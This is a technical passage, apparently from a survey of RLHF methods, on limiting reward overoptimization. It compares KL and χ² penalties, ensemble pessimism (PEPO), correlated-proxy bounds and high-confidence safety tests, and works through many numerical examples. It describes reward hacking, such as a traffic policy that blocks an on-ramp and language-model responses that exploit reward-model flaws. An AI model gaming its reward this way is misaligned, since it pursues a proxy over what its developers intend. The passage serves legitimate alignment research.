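The guarantee for the original objective is also weak unless the rewards have a narrow range. Suppose there are only 1,000 candidate reward functions with values between 0 and 1, and the data cover the comparison policy well (a coverage coefficient of 1). Ignoring a small KL term, limiting the loss to 0.1 with 95% confidence takes about 284,000 comparisons. If rewards range from 0 to 5, limiting the loss to 0.5, which is also a tenth of the range, takes about 30 billion.

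The theorem prescribes values for $\eta$ and $\beta$, but practitioners tune them. With 60,000 comparisons, the prescribed $\beta$ is 0.004, while Barla and colleagues used 0.1 when they tested the method. Liu and colleagues trained two series of 7-billion-parameter models and found that RPO reduced overoptimization and consistently outperformed DPO.

### The case against KL regularization

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL penalty is too weak to prevent overoptimization. Let $e(x,y)$ be the error in the learned reward and $\pi_{\text{data}}$ the policy that generated the compared responses. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the amount by which the learned reward overstates a policy's value is at most

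$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[e]\;\le\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_x\sum_y\frac{\pi(y|x)^2}{\pi_{\text{data}}(y|x)}}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{data}}}[e^2]}.$$

The second factor is the typical error on responses like those in the data, and training can make it small. The first factor measures coverage and must be limited in some other way. It contains squared probability ratios, whereas the KL divergence averages the logarithms of the ratios and can stay small when the ratios are enormous.

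Suppose one in a million responses in the data is of a certain kind, and the learned reward is too high by 1 for that kind and correct for all others. Its root-mean-square error on the data is only 0.001. A policy that gives such responses 10% of the time has a KL divergence of 1.06 from the data policy, but its value is overstated by 0.1. The squared ratio of the policy's probabilities to the data policy's, averaged over the data, is about 10,000, so a penalty on that average would rule the policy out.

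Huang and colleagues' method, χ²-regularized preference optimization (χ²PO), adds such a penalty. The χ² divergence is the sum of squared ratios minus one, which is also the quantity $D$ that conservative Q-learning penalizes. With the reference policy standing in for the data policy, the objective is

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})-\frac{\beta}{2}\,\chi^2(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

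Setting the derivative to zero shows that, for the best policy,

$$\hat r(x,y)=\beta\left[\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}+\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\right]+\text{a constant for each prompt}.$$

The function linking the probability ratio $z$ to the reward changes from $\log z$ in DPO to $z+\log z$, and the rest of the DPO loss stays the same. The logarithm is still needed because $z$ can't be negative, so $z$ alone couldn't represent very low rewards.

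The new link matters most for rare responses. Suppose a response has a reference probability of one in a million and a learned reward 1 higher than the others', with $\beta=0.1$. Training with the KL penalty alone multiplies its probability by about 22,000, to roughly 2%. Adding the χ² term reduces that factor to about 9. The drawback is that the χ² term equally limits a rare response that really is better by 1.

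According to Barla and colleagues, the guarantee for χ²PO limits the loss to order $e^{2R_{\max}}\sqrt{C\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)/N}$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward, $C$ is the comparison policy's coverage coefficient, $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies and $N$ is the number of comparisons. Unlike the result for RPO, this guarantee doesn't need a convexity condition. But setting the penalty to achieve this bound requires knowing $C$. Otherwise $C^2$ replaces $C$, and a policy with a coefficient of 10 needs ten times as many comparisons for the same guarantee. At $R_{\max}=10$, the value in Barla and colleagues' tests, the exponential factor is about 485 million.

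The reference policy must also be the policy that generated the compared responses. Barla and colleagues tested this condition in a simulation with three responses, where the best response made up 93% of the data. When the reference policy matched the data, χ²PO did better than DPO. They then changed the reference policy so that it gave the best response only 0.025% of the time. The sum of squared ratios for always giving that response rose from 1.08 to 4,000, although annotators had compared it more than any other. χ²PO therefore discounted its high estimated reward as unreliable and chose a worse response.

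Such a mismatch is common because developers often train small models on comparisons of responses from larger ones. UltraFeedback, a widely used data set, contains responses from many models, including GPT-4. The developers of a small model can't calculate GPT-4's probabilities, so they can't use it as the reference.

### The lowest of several estimates

Disagreement among several reward models provides a measure of uncertainty that doesn't depend on the reference policy. *Reward model ensembles help mitigate overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar et al., 2023) studied policies trained on the combined scores of several reward models, with the minimum as one way to combine them. If three models give one response 6, 5 and 2 and another 4.1, 4.0 and 3.9, the first has the higher average but the second has the higher minimum. Taking the minimum doesn't protect against an error that all the models share,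 such as a preference for long answers learned from the same annotators.

PEPO, the method of Barla and colleagues, applies this idea to DPO. It splits the comparisons into $L$ disjoint subsets and trains one policy on each, so chance errors in one policy are independent of those in the others. The policies tend to disagree where comparisons are scarce, so the method can be used without knowing which policy generated the data.

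Each policy's training also includes a small pessimistic shift $\lambda$:

$$\max_\pi\sum\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^+|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+|x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^-|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-|x)}+\lambda\Big).$$

With a positive $\lambda$, a smaller difference between the two responses is enough to explain the annotators' choice. In theory, $\lambda$ depends on the number of comparisons. If one response beat another $k$ times out of $m$, the shift lowers its estimated chance of winning from $k/m$ to $k/(m+2)$. For three wins out of four, the estimate falls from 75% to 50%, but for 150 out of 200 it falls only to 74%.

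PEPO then combines the policies by taking the lowest probability that any of them gives to each response:

$$\pi_{\text{out}}(y|x)\;\propto\;\min_{\ell}\;\pi_\ell(y|x)\,e^{-\zeta_\ell(x)}.$$

The correction $\zeta_\ell(x)$ puts the policies' implied rewards on a common scale, because each is known only up to a constant that depends on the prompt. The result is exactly the policy that RLHF with a KL penalty would produce from the lowest of the $L$ implied rewards.

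Adding up these minimums over all possible responses is infeasible, but rejection sampling doesn't require the sum. Suppose that, after the correction, one policy gives three responses probabilities of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and another gives them (0.5, 0.1, 0.4). The minimums are (0.5, 0.1, 0.1), which add up to 0.7. The sampler draws a response from the first policy and accepts it with a probability equal to the response's minimum divided by its probability under the first policy. The acceptance probabilities are therefore 83%, 33% and 100%. The sampler accepts 70% of draws overall, and the accepted responses have probabilities of 71%, 14% and 14%. When the policies disagree more, the minimums add up to less and the sampler needs more attempts.

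### What the theorem requires and what the tests used

For a finite number of prompts $|X|$ and responses $|A|$, Barla and colleagues prove that PEPO's loss relative to a comparison policy is at most of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{C\,e^{R_{\max}}\,|X|\,|A|^2\ln(1/\delta)}{N}},$$

apart from logarithmic factors. The bound depends on the coverage of the comparison policy only, and the user doesn't have to know $C$ or the data policy. But the factor $|A|^2$ makes it useless for whole responses. With $10^{470}$ possible responses of a hundred tokens, $|A|^2$ is $10^{940}$. Barla and colleagues regard a similar result for general policy classes as the most important open problem.

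The required number of policies is also far larger than the number used in practice. For any one pair of responses, the chance that even the lowest of the $L$ estimates is too high is at most $e^{-2L/7}$. Covering every pair at once requires

$$L\ge\frac{7}{2}\ln\frac{|X||A|^2}{\delta}.$$

For one prompt with 20 responses and 95% confidence, the formula gives 32 policies. In Barla and colleagues' simulation of that size, three worked best, and larger ensembles learned more slowly because each policy had less data. For responses of a hundred tokens, the formula gives about 7,600 policies. The language-model tests used two to four, and the bound on the error rate for a single pair is 56% with two policies and 32% with four. The tests also used $\lambda = 0.1$ for all pairs, and changing it made little difference, so the pessimism came mainly from taking the minimum.

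In the tests, models trained on UltraFeedback were scored by how often a 70-billion-parameter Llama model preferred their answers to the starting model's on 805 prompts. DPO's win rate rose for the first few epochs (passes through the data) and then fell sharply, while PEPO's rose and levelled off when its ensemble had enough policies. Three were enough for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and two for the 7-billion-parameter models. Stopping DPO when its loss on held-out comparisons was lowest didn't solve the problem, because its win rate peaked at a different time.

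| Method | Treated as a sign of uncertainty | Win rate, Llama 8B | Win rate, Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO with supervised loss | Leaving the recorded responses | 69.7% | 72.4% |
| χ²PO | Large probability ratios to the reference | 70.7% | 82.8% |
| PEPO | Disagreement between separately trained policies | 76.1% | 87.2% |

PEPO's lead over χ²PO is about 2.5 standard errors for both models, if the errors are independent. But these standard errors reflect variation between prompts, not between training runs, and every run used the same random seed. Each figure comes from the method's best epoch, so all are probably somewhat too high, and they don't measure how far a method declines afterwards. Barla and colleagues applied the supervised loss to both preferred and rejected responses, whereas Liu and colleagues had used only the preferred ones, so the first row doesn't test RPO in its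 original form. Barla and colleagues also tested PEPO on the 34-billion-parameter model Yi-34B and report that it still performed convincingly.

Training several policies takes few extra resources because they share one frozen network, and each adds only 0.5% to 1.5% to its parameter count. Generating responses is more demanding because the rejection sampler accepted fewer responses as training went on and often reached its limit of about 16 attempts. Evaluating the Llama model this way took about 80 hours on one A100 GPU.

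The results in the table therefore come from a faster version that takes the minimum for each token instead of each response, which reduced evaluation time to about 1.25 hours. This version is at least as pessimistic, but greater pessimism can increase the estimation error in its bound. Another variant replaces the minimum with the average probability minus the standard deviation times a multiplier. It accepted about 80% of responses with a multiplier of 0.1, but the proof requires a multiplier of $\sqrt{L-1}$, which is 1.41 for three policies.

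PEPO also produces an ensemble instead of a single model, and generating each response requires all the models in it. Barla and colleagues therefore recommend it only as the last step of training.

### Distance inside the reward model

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, measure uncertainty by how unusual a response looks inside the reward model. They first train the reward model to compress each response into a short internal representation $h$, which should keep the information that predicts human preferences and discard the rest. The aim is to remove misleading cues such as length. They then calculate the mean $\mu$ and covariance $S$ of these representations for responses from the fine-tuned starting model. During reinforcement learning, they penalize responses with a large Mahalanobis distance

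$$\sqrt{(h-\mu)^\top S^{-1}(h-\mu)}.$$

This has the same form as the penalty of Zhu and colleagues, with $\mu$ in place of the reference vector. But $S$ describes how the starting model's responses vary, while $\Sigma$ describes how the compared responses differed. A response can be typical of the starting model even if annotators never compared anything like it. The distance also doesn't include the number of comparisons, so it can't serve as a margin of error by itself. Miao and colleagues prove that their penalty is equivalent to a pessimistic objective, but only within the reward model's internal representation. If the compression discards something that people care about, two responses that differ only in that respect receive the same penalty.

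The evidence for the penalty is mainly empirical. Across four language models and 15 data sets, responses that exploited flaws in the reward model consistently had representations far from those of the starting model's responses. GPT-4 identified the exploitative responses, so the finding depends partly on how accurately it did so.

Miao and colleagues argue that KL regularization is too strict, while Huang and colleagues argue that it is too weak. Both can be right, because a harmless change of wording can alter many token probabilities and incur a large KL penalty, while a response with a badly overestimated reward can become far more common and incur only a small one. A penalty based on the reward model's internal representations allows the change of wording and can still prevent the overestimated response from becoming more common, provided that its representation is unusual.

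The trainer still has to choose the strength of the penalty. To guide this choice, Miao and colleagues use a significance test, with a threshold such as 1%, to flag responses whose distance is too large to be plausible for the starting model, and they track the share flagged. The test assumes that the representations follow a normal distribution. If they do, a 1% threshold also flags about 1% of the starting model's own responses, so the trainer should look for a rise above that level.

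## Does a pessimistic RLHF objective guarantee a policy no worse than the reference?

A pessimistic RLHF objective guarantees a policy no worse than the reference if it ranks policies by their worst-case gain over the reference, the set of rewards it considers includes the true one, and the optimizer finds a policy that scores at least as well as the reference on that objective. The proof is short, but practical methods usually fail at least one of these conditions.

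### Ranking policies by their gain over the reference

Let $\mathcal R$ be the set of reward functions that fit the comparisons well enough to be plausible, such as the ellipsoid of Zhu and colleagues. The learner chooses

$$\hat\pi\in\arg\max_\pi\;\min_{r\in\mathcal R}\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r]\big).$$

The proof is the one for robust baseline regret, with uncertain rewards in place of uncertain environments. The reference scores zero, so if the true reward $r^*$ is in $\mathcal R$,

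$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[r^*]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r^*]\;\ge\;\min_{r\in\mathcal R}\big(\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r]\big)\;\ge\;0.$$

If $\mathcal R$ contains $r^*$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, the new policy is no worse than the reference with at least that probability, however many policies the search considers. Both policies answer the same prompts, so the unknown constant in each prompt's reward cancels. The guarantee still holds after subtracting a KL penalty, because the penalty is zero at the reference. The true gain is then at least $\beta$ times the new policy's KL divergence from the reference.

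For linear rewards, this objective is the pessimistic score of Zhu and colleagues with $v$ set to the reference policy's average feature vector. Write $u=\mathbb{E}_\pi\phi-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\phi$. The score becomes

$$\hat J(\pi)=u^\top\hat\theta-f\sqrt{u^\top(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}u},$$

and both terms vanish at the reference, where $u=0$. The developer can estimate the average features by sampling responses from the reference, which takes no annotators.

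With any other $v$, the reference gets a penalty too, and the new policy may be worse by up to $2f$ times the norm of $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\phi-v$. In the earlier example with detail and humour, $f$ was 0.05 and one unit of humour had a norm of 10. If $v$ differs from the reference's average by half a unit of humour, the loss can be up to $2\times0.05\times5=0.5$, more than half the estimated value of a full unit of humour. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as $v$, which may be far from the reference's average if other models wrote the compared responses.

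### How absolute pessimism can fail

Absolute pessimism ranks policies by their lower bounds alone. Suppose the reference always gives one response and the learner considers replacing it with another:

| Response | Plausible rewards | True reward | Lower bound | Worst-case gain over the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference's response | 0.2 to 1.8 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Alternative | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | −1.4 |

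Both intervals contain the true reward, so the statistics are correct. Ranking by lower bounds still switches to the alternative, which reduces the true reward by 0.5. Relative pessimism keeps the reference, because the alternative's gain could be as low as 0.4 − 1.8 = −1.4.

Absolute pessimism still limits the loss to 1.6, the width of the reference's interval, because it chooses the alternative only if the alternative's lower bound is above 0.2, and the reference's true reward is at most 1.8. A KL penalty can reduce the loss further. If the reference gave the alternative 1% of the time and $\beta=0.1$, training on the lower bounds would raise that share to about 7% and lower the average true reward by only 0.03.

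Relative pessimism can also make the learner miss a real improvement. If the alternative were really worth 1.5, with an interval from 1.4 to 1.6, its worst-case gain would be −0.4, so the learner would reject it. Comparing the two responses directly would help because it narrows the range of possible differences between their values, even if each value stays uncertain.

### When other models wrote the responses

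If the reference wrote the compared responses, the data usually cover its behaviour well and give it a narrow interval, so absolute and relative pessimism tend to agree. The table describes the opposite case, where annotators have seen many responses like the alternative's and few like the reference's. This can happen when a developer trains a small model on UltraFeedback. The reference's lower bound is then low because of who wrote the data, and under absolute pessimism that is a reason to abandon the reference. The proof for relative pessimism doesn't depend on who wrote the responses, and poor coverage of the reference only makes the learner slower to move away from it.

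Methods based on DPO need more than this. The guarantee for χ²PO assumes that the reference generated the data, and RPO, as Barla and colleagues point out, needs a baseline policy that the data cover well. If RPO's baseline were the reference, the argument above would limit its loss, in terms of its misfit penalty $\mathcal L$, to

$$\frac{\mathcal L(r^*)-\min_r\mathcal L(r)}{\eta},$$

which is small if the true reward fits the data nearly as well as the best-fitting one. In practice, RPO uses the preferred responses as its baseline, so its zero point is the quality of those responses. That is a higher standard if a stronger model wrote them. But a small model may be unable to reproduce them, and then no available policy is sure to score zero.

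PEPO centres each policy's implied reward on its average over the compared responses to the same prompt, so the data, not the reference, also set its zero point. It then takes the minimum separately for each response, which can favour a response that is worse than the reference under every model. Suppose the reference gives responses a and b half the time each. One reward model scores them 1 and −1, the other scores them −1 and 1, and both score a third response, c, at −0.5. The reference averages 0 under both models, so c is worse under both. But the separate minimums are −1 for a, −1 for b and −0.5 for c, so training on them favours c. To avoid this, the learner would have to compute each policy's average gain over the reference under each model before taking the minimum.

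Miao and colleagues penalise each response for its distance from the reference's average representation. For the reference's own responses, the average squared distance equals the number of dimensions in the representation. A policy that gives only the most typical responses therefore has a lower penalty than the reference, and could score higher on the objective even with a slightly lower reward.

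KL and χ² penalties are zero at the reference, but the proof also requires the penalty to be at least as large as the possible error in the estimated gain. As Huang and colleagues argued, a small KL divergence doesn't ensure this.

### Which parts of the older methods carry over

| Safe policy improvement | Pessimistic RLHF | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline policy | Reference policy | Exact in the proof if the objective measures gain over the reference |
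| Average squared probability ratio | χ² divergence plus one | Exact if the reference generated the data |
| Visit count | Coverage by the comparisons | Exact for features that vary separately; an analogy for text |
| Confidence level $1-\delta$ | Penalty weight | An analogy, unless the developer calculates the weight from $\delta$ |
| Held-out safety test and No Solution Found | Usually nothing | None |

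In practice, the RLHF reference resembles the baseline in safe policy improvement less closely than it does in the proof. A baseline such as a hospital's old protocol has a record of use, but the reference is often a fine-tuned model that nobody has deployed, and it may be worse than the product already in use.

In the detail and humour example, the norm of 10 for humour is $\sqrt{1000/10}$, where 1000 is the number of pairs and 10 is the number in which humour varied. Since $f$ shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt n$, the penalty on a feature that varied in $m$ pairs shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt m$, just as an error radius shrinks with the number of visits. A language model has no such count, because whole responses almost never recur and their features overlap.

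The penalty weight is the easiest entry to misread. A developer who tries five values of $\beta$ and keeps the best has chosen how cautious to be, but that choice does not imply any error rate.

### Errors that more comparisons don't remove

A confidence set accounts for sampling error and, as data accumulates, shrinks around the reward that best explains the annotators' choices. If the annotators prefer a confident tone to accuracy, collecting a hundred times as many comparisons will make the set about ten times narrower, but it will still be centred on the wrong reward. With enough comparisons, the set will exclude the reward the developer intended, and the guarantee will cover what annotators prefer without covering accuracy.

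*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) derives a guarantee for systematic errors. It requires only that the proxy reward have a positive correlation $r$ with the true reward over the states and actions that a reference policy visits. Elsewhere, the two rewards can differ by any amount. The paper defines reward hacking as optimizing such a proxy and earning less true reward than the reference policy, so its threshold is the same as in safe policy improvement. In its traffic example, the proxy is average speed and the true goal is short commutes. A policy trained on the proxy parks a car on the on-ramp, which keeps the highway fast but leaves the cars behind it waiting indefinitely.

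To derive the bound, rescale both rewards to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one under the reference. Call the rescaled true reward $Z$ and the rescaled proxy $\tilde Z$. The new policy's true gain is $G=\mathbb{E}_\pi[Z]$ and its proxy gain is $\tilde G=\mathbb{E}_\pi[\tilde Z]$, both in standard deviations. The part of the proxy that the true reward doesn't explain is $\tilde Z-rZ$. Its mean under the reference is zero and its variance is

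$$1+r^2-2r\cdot r=1-r^2.$$

Let $w$ be the ratio of the new policy's probability of an outcome to the reference's. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

$$\tilde G-rG=\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[(w-1)(\tilde Z-rZ)\big]\le\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[(w-1)^2]}\,\sqrt{1-r^2}=\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2},$$

because the average of $(w-1)^2$ is the χ² divergence. Rearranging gives

$$G\;\ge\;\frac{\tilde G-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}}{r}.$$

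With $r=0.8$, a proxy gain of 1 and $\chi^2=1$, the true gain is at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5. With $\chi^2=4$, the bound is (1 − 1.2)/0.8 = −0.25, so the policy may be worse than the reference. The bound reaches zero at $\chi^2\approx2.8$. For a given policy, a lower correlation always gives a weaker bound, despite the division by $r$, because the proxy gain can never exceed $\sqrt{\chi^2}$.

Best-of-$n$ sampling shows how little optimization this permits. If the proxy is normally distributed, with the same distribution for every prompt, keeping the highest-scoring of $n$ responses gives $\chi^2=(n-1)^2/(2n-1)$. With $r=0.8$, the guaranteed gain peaks at 0.45 with five responses and disappears at 22. If the proxy's errors were harmless normal noise, the true gain at 22 would be about 1.5. The bound is much lower because it allows for the errors to be concentrated in the selected responses.

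Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, calculate the exact worst case over all rewards with correlation $r$:

$$G\;\ge\;r\tilde G-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-\tilde G^2}.$$

For $r=0.8$ and a proxy gain of 1, the exact version guarantees 0.8 instead of 0.5 at $\chi^2=1$, but −0.24 instead of −0.25 at $\chi^2=4$. Both bounds are positive under the same condition, $\tilde G>\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$, so the exact version guarantees larger gains but doesn't certify any additional policy as better than the reference. Every reward in Liu and colleagues' set gives the reference the same average, so absolute and relative pessimism rank policies identically here.

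### What the correlation bound assumes

The bound requires a value for $r$, which depends on a true reward that nobody observes during training. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if a learned reward's mean squared error under the reference is at most $\epsilon$ times the true reward's variance, then $r$ is at least $1-\epsilon$. But a developer who measures the error against the same annotators' judgements will miss any bias those annotators share.

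A developer could instead ask trusted experts to score some of the reference's responses. If 100 scores gave a correlation of 0.8, a 95% lower bound on $r$ would be about 0.73 by the usual normal approximation, and the guaranteed gain at $\chi^2=1$ would fall from 0.5 to 0.43. Because the correlation is estimated from a sample, the guarantee on the gain then depends on a confidence bound on $r$.

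The new policy must also avoid any response the reference never produces, since the correlation doesn't bound the true reward on those responses. Language models give every response some probability, so they formally meet this condition, but the χ² divergence can still be enormous.

Even with the right $r$, the guarantee may not allow any change from the reference. For every correlation strictly between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a problem in which some policy improves on the reference in both true and proxy reward, but no policy has a positive bound. Maximizing the bound then returns a policy whose bound is zero, such as the reference. This resembles returning No Solution Found, although an optimizer working with estimated ratios might not return such a policy.

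In tasks with many steps, the penalty has to apply to changes from the reference in the policy's occupancy measure, which is how often it reaches each state and takes each action there. Penalizing changes in the action probabilities isn't enough. A policy that gives a diabetic patient slightly less insulin at every step stays close to the reference in each decision, yet the patient's blood sugar can drift far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on action probabilities alone can guarantee an improvement in general. When a language model gives a single response to a prompt, the two kinds of penalty are the same, but they can differ for agents that use tools or hold long conversations.

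### Tests with known true rewards

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in simulations of traffic, pandemic policy and insulin dosing, in a small gridworld, and in RLHF. For occupancy penalties, they trained a second network to estimate the probability ratios. The language model had 1.4 billion parameters, its proxy reward model had 70 million, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model supplied the "true" reward. The table gives median true rewards over five runs, with traffic and glucose in thousands:

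| Training objective | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Proxy without a penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| Proxy with KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| Proxy with χ² penalty on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 |
| Proxy with χ² penalty on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | Same as on actions |
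| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | Not trained |

Without a penalty, every policy ended up far below the reference. The occupancy penalty made the largest difference in glucose control, where penalties on actions didn't beat the reference. For the language model, χ² was only 0.13 better than KL at the median, but it was more consistent. When GPT-4o-mini compared the trained models' answers with the reference's, the five χ² models won 52% to 54% of the time. The KL models won 12% to 54% of the time, and one KL training run in five produced a model much worse than the reference, even with the best KL weight.

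Laidlaw and colleagues report results for the penalty weight that achieved the highest true reward, so these results don't show how the methods would do without access to that reward. Dividing the language model's best χ² weight by about three lowered its median true reward from 16.94 to 14.05, well below the reference. Increasing the χ² weight was much less risky. The median beat the reference at all five weights tested from 0.0008 to 0.08, while the KL penalty's median did so at only two of its nine weights.

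The tested weights also don't generally match the theory. In traffic and glucose control, the best weight for the χ² occupancy penalty was a fifth of the proxy's standard deviation, which is the weight the theorem gives for a correlation of 0.98. Liu and colleagues chose the correlation $r$ by a worst-case criterion and used 0.3 for traffic and 0.9 for glucose. In RLHF, the training loss penalized an estimate of χ² rather than its square root, so the theorem doesn't give a weight for it.

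Very strong penalties also led to policies worse than the reference. In glucose control, the largest χ² occupancy weight gave a median of −113.3, compared with −72.6 for the reference. An exact optimizer should avoid this, since it can always return the reference, which has zero penalty. The training algorithm and the estimated ratios evidently introduce errors that the theorem doesn't cover. Liu and colleagues found that the second network had received too few updates in the original method, so policies still reached situations the reference never visited. More updates made this considerably less frequent. But their bound on the error in the estimated ratios shrinks only as $n^{-1/4}$, so making it ten times smaller takes 10,000 times as many samples.

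Liu and colleagues report better worst-case rewards for their method in the environments both studies used. This is expected, because their method directly maximizes the worst-case reward. On the true reward, it was competitive with the earlier method. In RLHF, an ensemble of reward models improved only slightly on the reference and had a lower worst-case reward than their method.

The "true" reward in the RLHF tests, an 8-billion-parameter reward model, is also imperfect. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't train a language model on it because they found that enough optimization could exploit it too.

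### When the reference is weak

A policy guaranteed to be no worse than a poor reference may still be poor, and the penalty can keep it from getting much better. In the correlated-proxy bound, the guaranteed gain is at most $\frac{1-\sqrt{1-r^2}}{r}\sqrt{\chi^2}$. For $r=0.8$, this limit is half of $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, so a large guaranteed gain requires a large departure from the reference. In the pandemic simulation, the best penalty closed only about a fifth of the gap between the reference and a policy trained on the true reward. In traffic and glucose control, the χ² occupancy penalty closed more than four-fifths of the gap.

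Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, base this objection on tests in the same four simulated environments, using references such as policies that imitate a few demonstrations. They report that none of the divergence penalties they tried worked well, because these references were too poor. Their alternative compares the policy with the reference instead of keeping it close. It trains a policy on the proxy, asks for preferences between that policy's trajectories and the reference's, learns a correction to the proxy, and repeats. Averaged over three runs, the resulting policies outperformed the reference in every environment. Even with a randomly initialized reference, the method matched or beat the alternatives.

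The repeated comparisons show how the candidate differs from the reference, which is the information relative pessimism lacked in the earlier example. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that the policy is no worse than the reference once another round leaves it unchanged. By then, the corrected reward agrees with every preference between the two policies and the candidate is optimal under that reward, so its trajectories are at least as good as the reference's according to the annotators.

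The proof assumes that preferences contain no errors, that the comparisons include every trajectory either policy could produce, and that training finds the optimal policy. It therefore has no error rate $\delta$, and it doesn't cover the tests, which used simulated annotators who sometimes made mistakes. Unlike an offline method, the method also needs new human judgements in every round. The objection may apply less to language models, where Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues accept that a KL penalty can work well if the reference is good enough.

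Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, also see that keeping a policy near a reference to prevent reward hacking can limit its improvement. Before learning from each new piece of experience, their method simulates some further training with and without it, estimates the return of both resulting policies, and rejects the experience if including it lowers the estimate. In four gridworlds and three robot simulations, the method performed about as well as training on the true reward, while policies frozen after pretraining did substantially worse in the robot simulations.

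This check resembles a safety test, but it has no confidence level. If the estimated returns are within $\epsilon$ of the true ones, accepting a piece of experience makes the policy at most $2\epsilon$ worse than the same training without it. The bound covers one decision at a time, so the losses from many accepted pieces could add up. Opryshko and colleagues obtain the estimator by pretraining on data without reward hacking, and they acknowledge that this does not guarantee a small $\epsilon$ in general.

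## Can a language model be tested against its predecessor before release?

A developer can run a held-out safety test after any kind of training, pessimistic or not. Testing a language model is in one respect easier than testing a hospital protocol, because the developer can generate the new model's responses in private, where a bad one harms nobody, so the test doesn't need importance weights. Judging the responses costs more than generating them.

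### A safety test on a learned cost

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* applies the Seldonian framework to language models. It descends directly from the 2015 work, since Philip Thomas is an author of both. In its method, HC-RLHF, annotators mark which of two responses is more helpful and, separately, which is more harmful. The developer fits a reward model to the helpfulness labels and a cost model $C$ to the harm labels, each with the Bradley–Terry loss. An earlier method, Safe RLHF, also maximized reward while limiting the average cost, but it attached no confidence level to that limit.

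HC-RLHF divides the prompts into a training set and a test set. In training, it maximizes the reward with a KL penalty, subject to

$$\bar C + K s_C \le \tau, \qquad K = 4\,\frac{t_B}{\sqrt{B}} + 2\,\frac{t_n}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $\bar C$ and $s_C$ are the mean and standard deviation of the cost of the model's responses, and $\tau$ is the highest average cost the user will accept. $B$ is the number of responses in a training batch, $n$ is the number of test prompts, and $t_B$ and $t_n$ are quantiles of Student's distribution, both about 1.3 for $\delta=0.1$. The multipliers 4 and 2 are settings that worked well in experiments.

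With $B=128$ and $n=4{,}000$, $K$ is about 0.5, so training aims for an average cost half a standard deviation below the threshold, while the test requires a margin of only 0.02 standard deviations. Like the predicted bound in the 2015 algorithm, the inflated constraint is meant to produce a candidate likely to pass. Its extra strictness is an allowance for overfitting to the training data.

Training enforces the constraint through a penalty weight $\lambda$ that rises while the model violates it. Apart from a constant, each response loses

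$$\lambda\left[C+\frac{K}{2s_C}(C-\bar C)^2\right]$$

from its reward. The squared term comes from the standard deviation in the constraint and has an odd side effect. With $K=0.5$, the penalty shrinks as a response becomes less harmful, but only until its cost is two standard deviations below the average. Beyond that point the penalty grows again, because an unusually harmless response also increases the spread.

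After training, the candidate answers the held-out prompts and the cost model scores its answers. HC-RLHF returns the candidate if the upper bound

$$\bar C+t_n\frac{s_C}{\sqrt n}$$

is at most $\tau$, and otherwise returns No Solution Found. With 4,000 prompts, a standard deviation of 5 and $\tau=0$, the average cost must be below about −0.10. The probability of returning a model whose true average cost exceeds $\tau$ is then at most $\delta$, by the same argument as for the 2015 algorithm.

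The bound uses a t-test, so the method is semi-safe in the older terminology. The paper also gives a version based on Hoeffding's inequality, which requires costs to fall within a known range. If that range were 40 units wide, the margin in the example would grow from 0.10 to 0.68. Both versions assume that users will send the same mix of prompts as the test set, but users who want harmful answers may rephrase their requests to avoid detection.

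### Results on three small models

The experiments on Qwen2-1.5B measured how often the method fails. With $\tau=0$, $\delta=0.1$ and 1,000 resampled training examples in each of 30 trials, all 30 candidates passed the safety test and none was unsafe on a large held-out data set. If the true failure rate were 10% and the trials were independent, the chance of seeing no failures would be 4%. But the test never rejected a candidate, so releasing every candidate without a test would have given the same result. The trials are evidence that the inflated constraint produces models well below the threshold, but they don't show how well the test catches unsafe ones.

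The Llama-3.2-3B experiment had one trial at each of five thresholds, with 72,000 training examples and 4,000 reserved for the test. Safe RLHF produced a safe model at thresholds of 0, −4 and −7 but an unsafe one at −9 and −12, while HC-RLHF produced a safe model at all five. One trial per threshold can't establish a failure rate. For Qwen2.5-3B, the paper reports only comparisons of response quality, with no pass or failure rates.

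In those comparisons, GPT-4o-mini judged responses to 100 test prompts:

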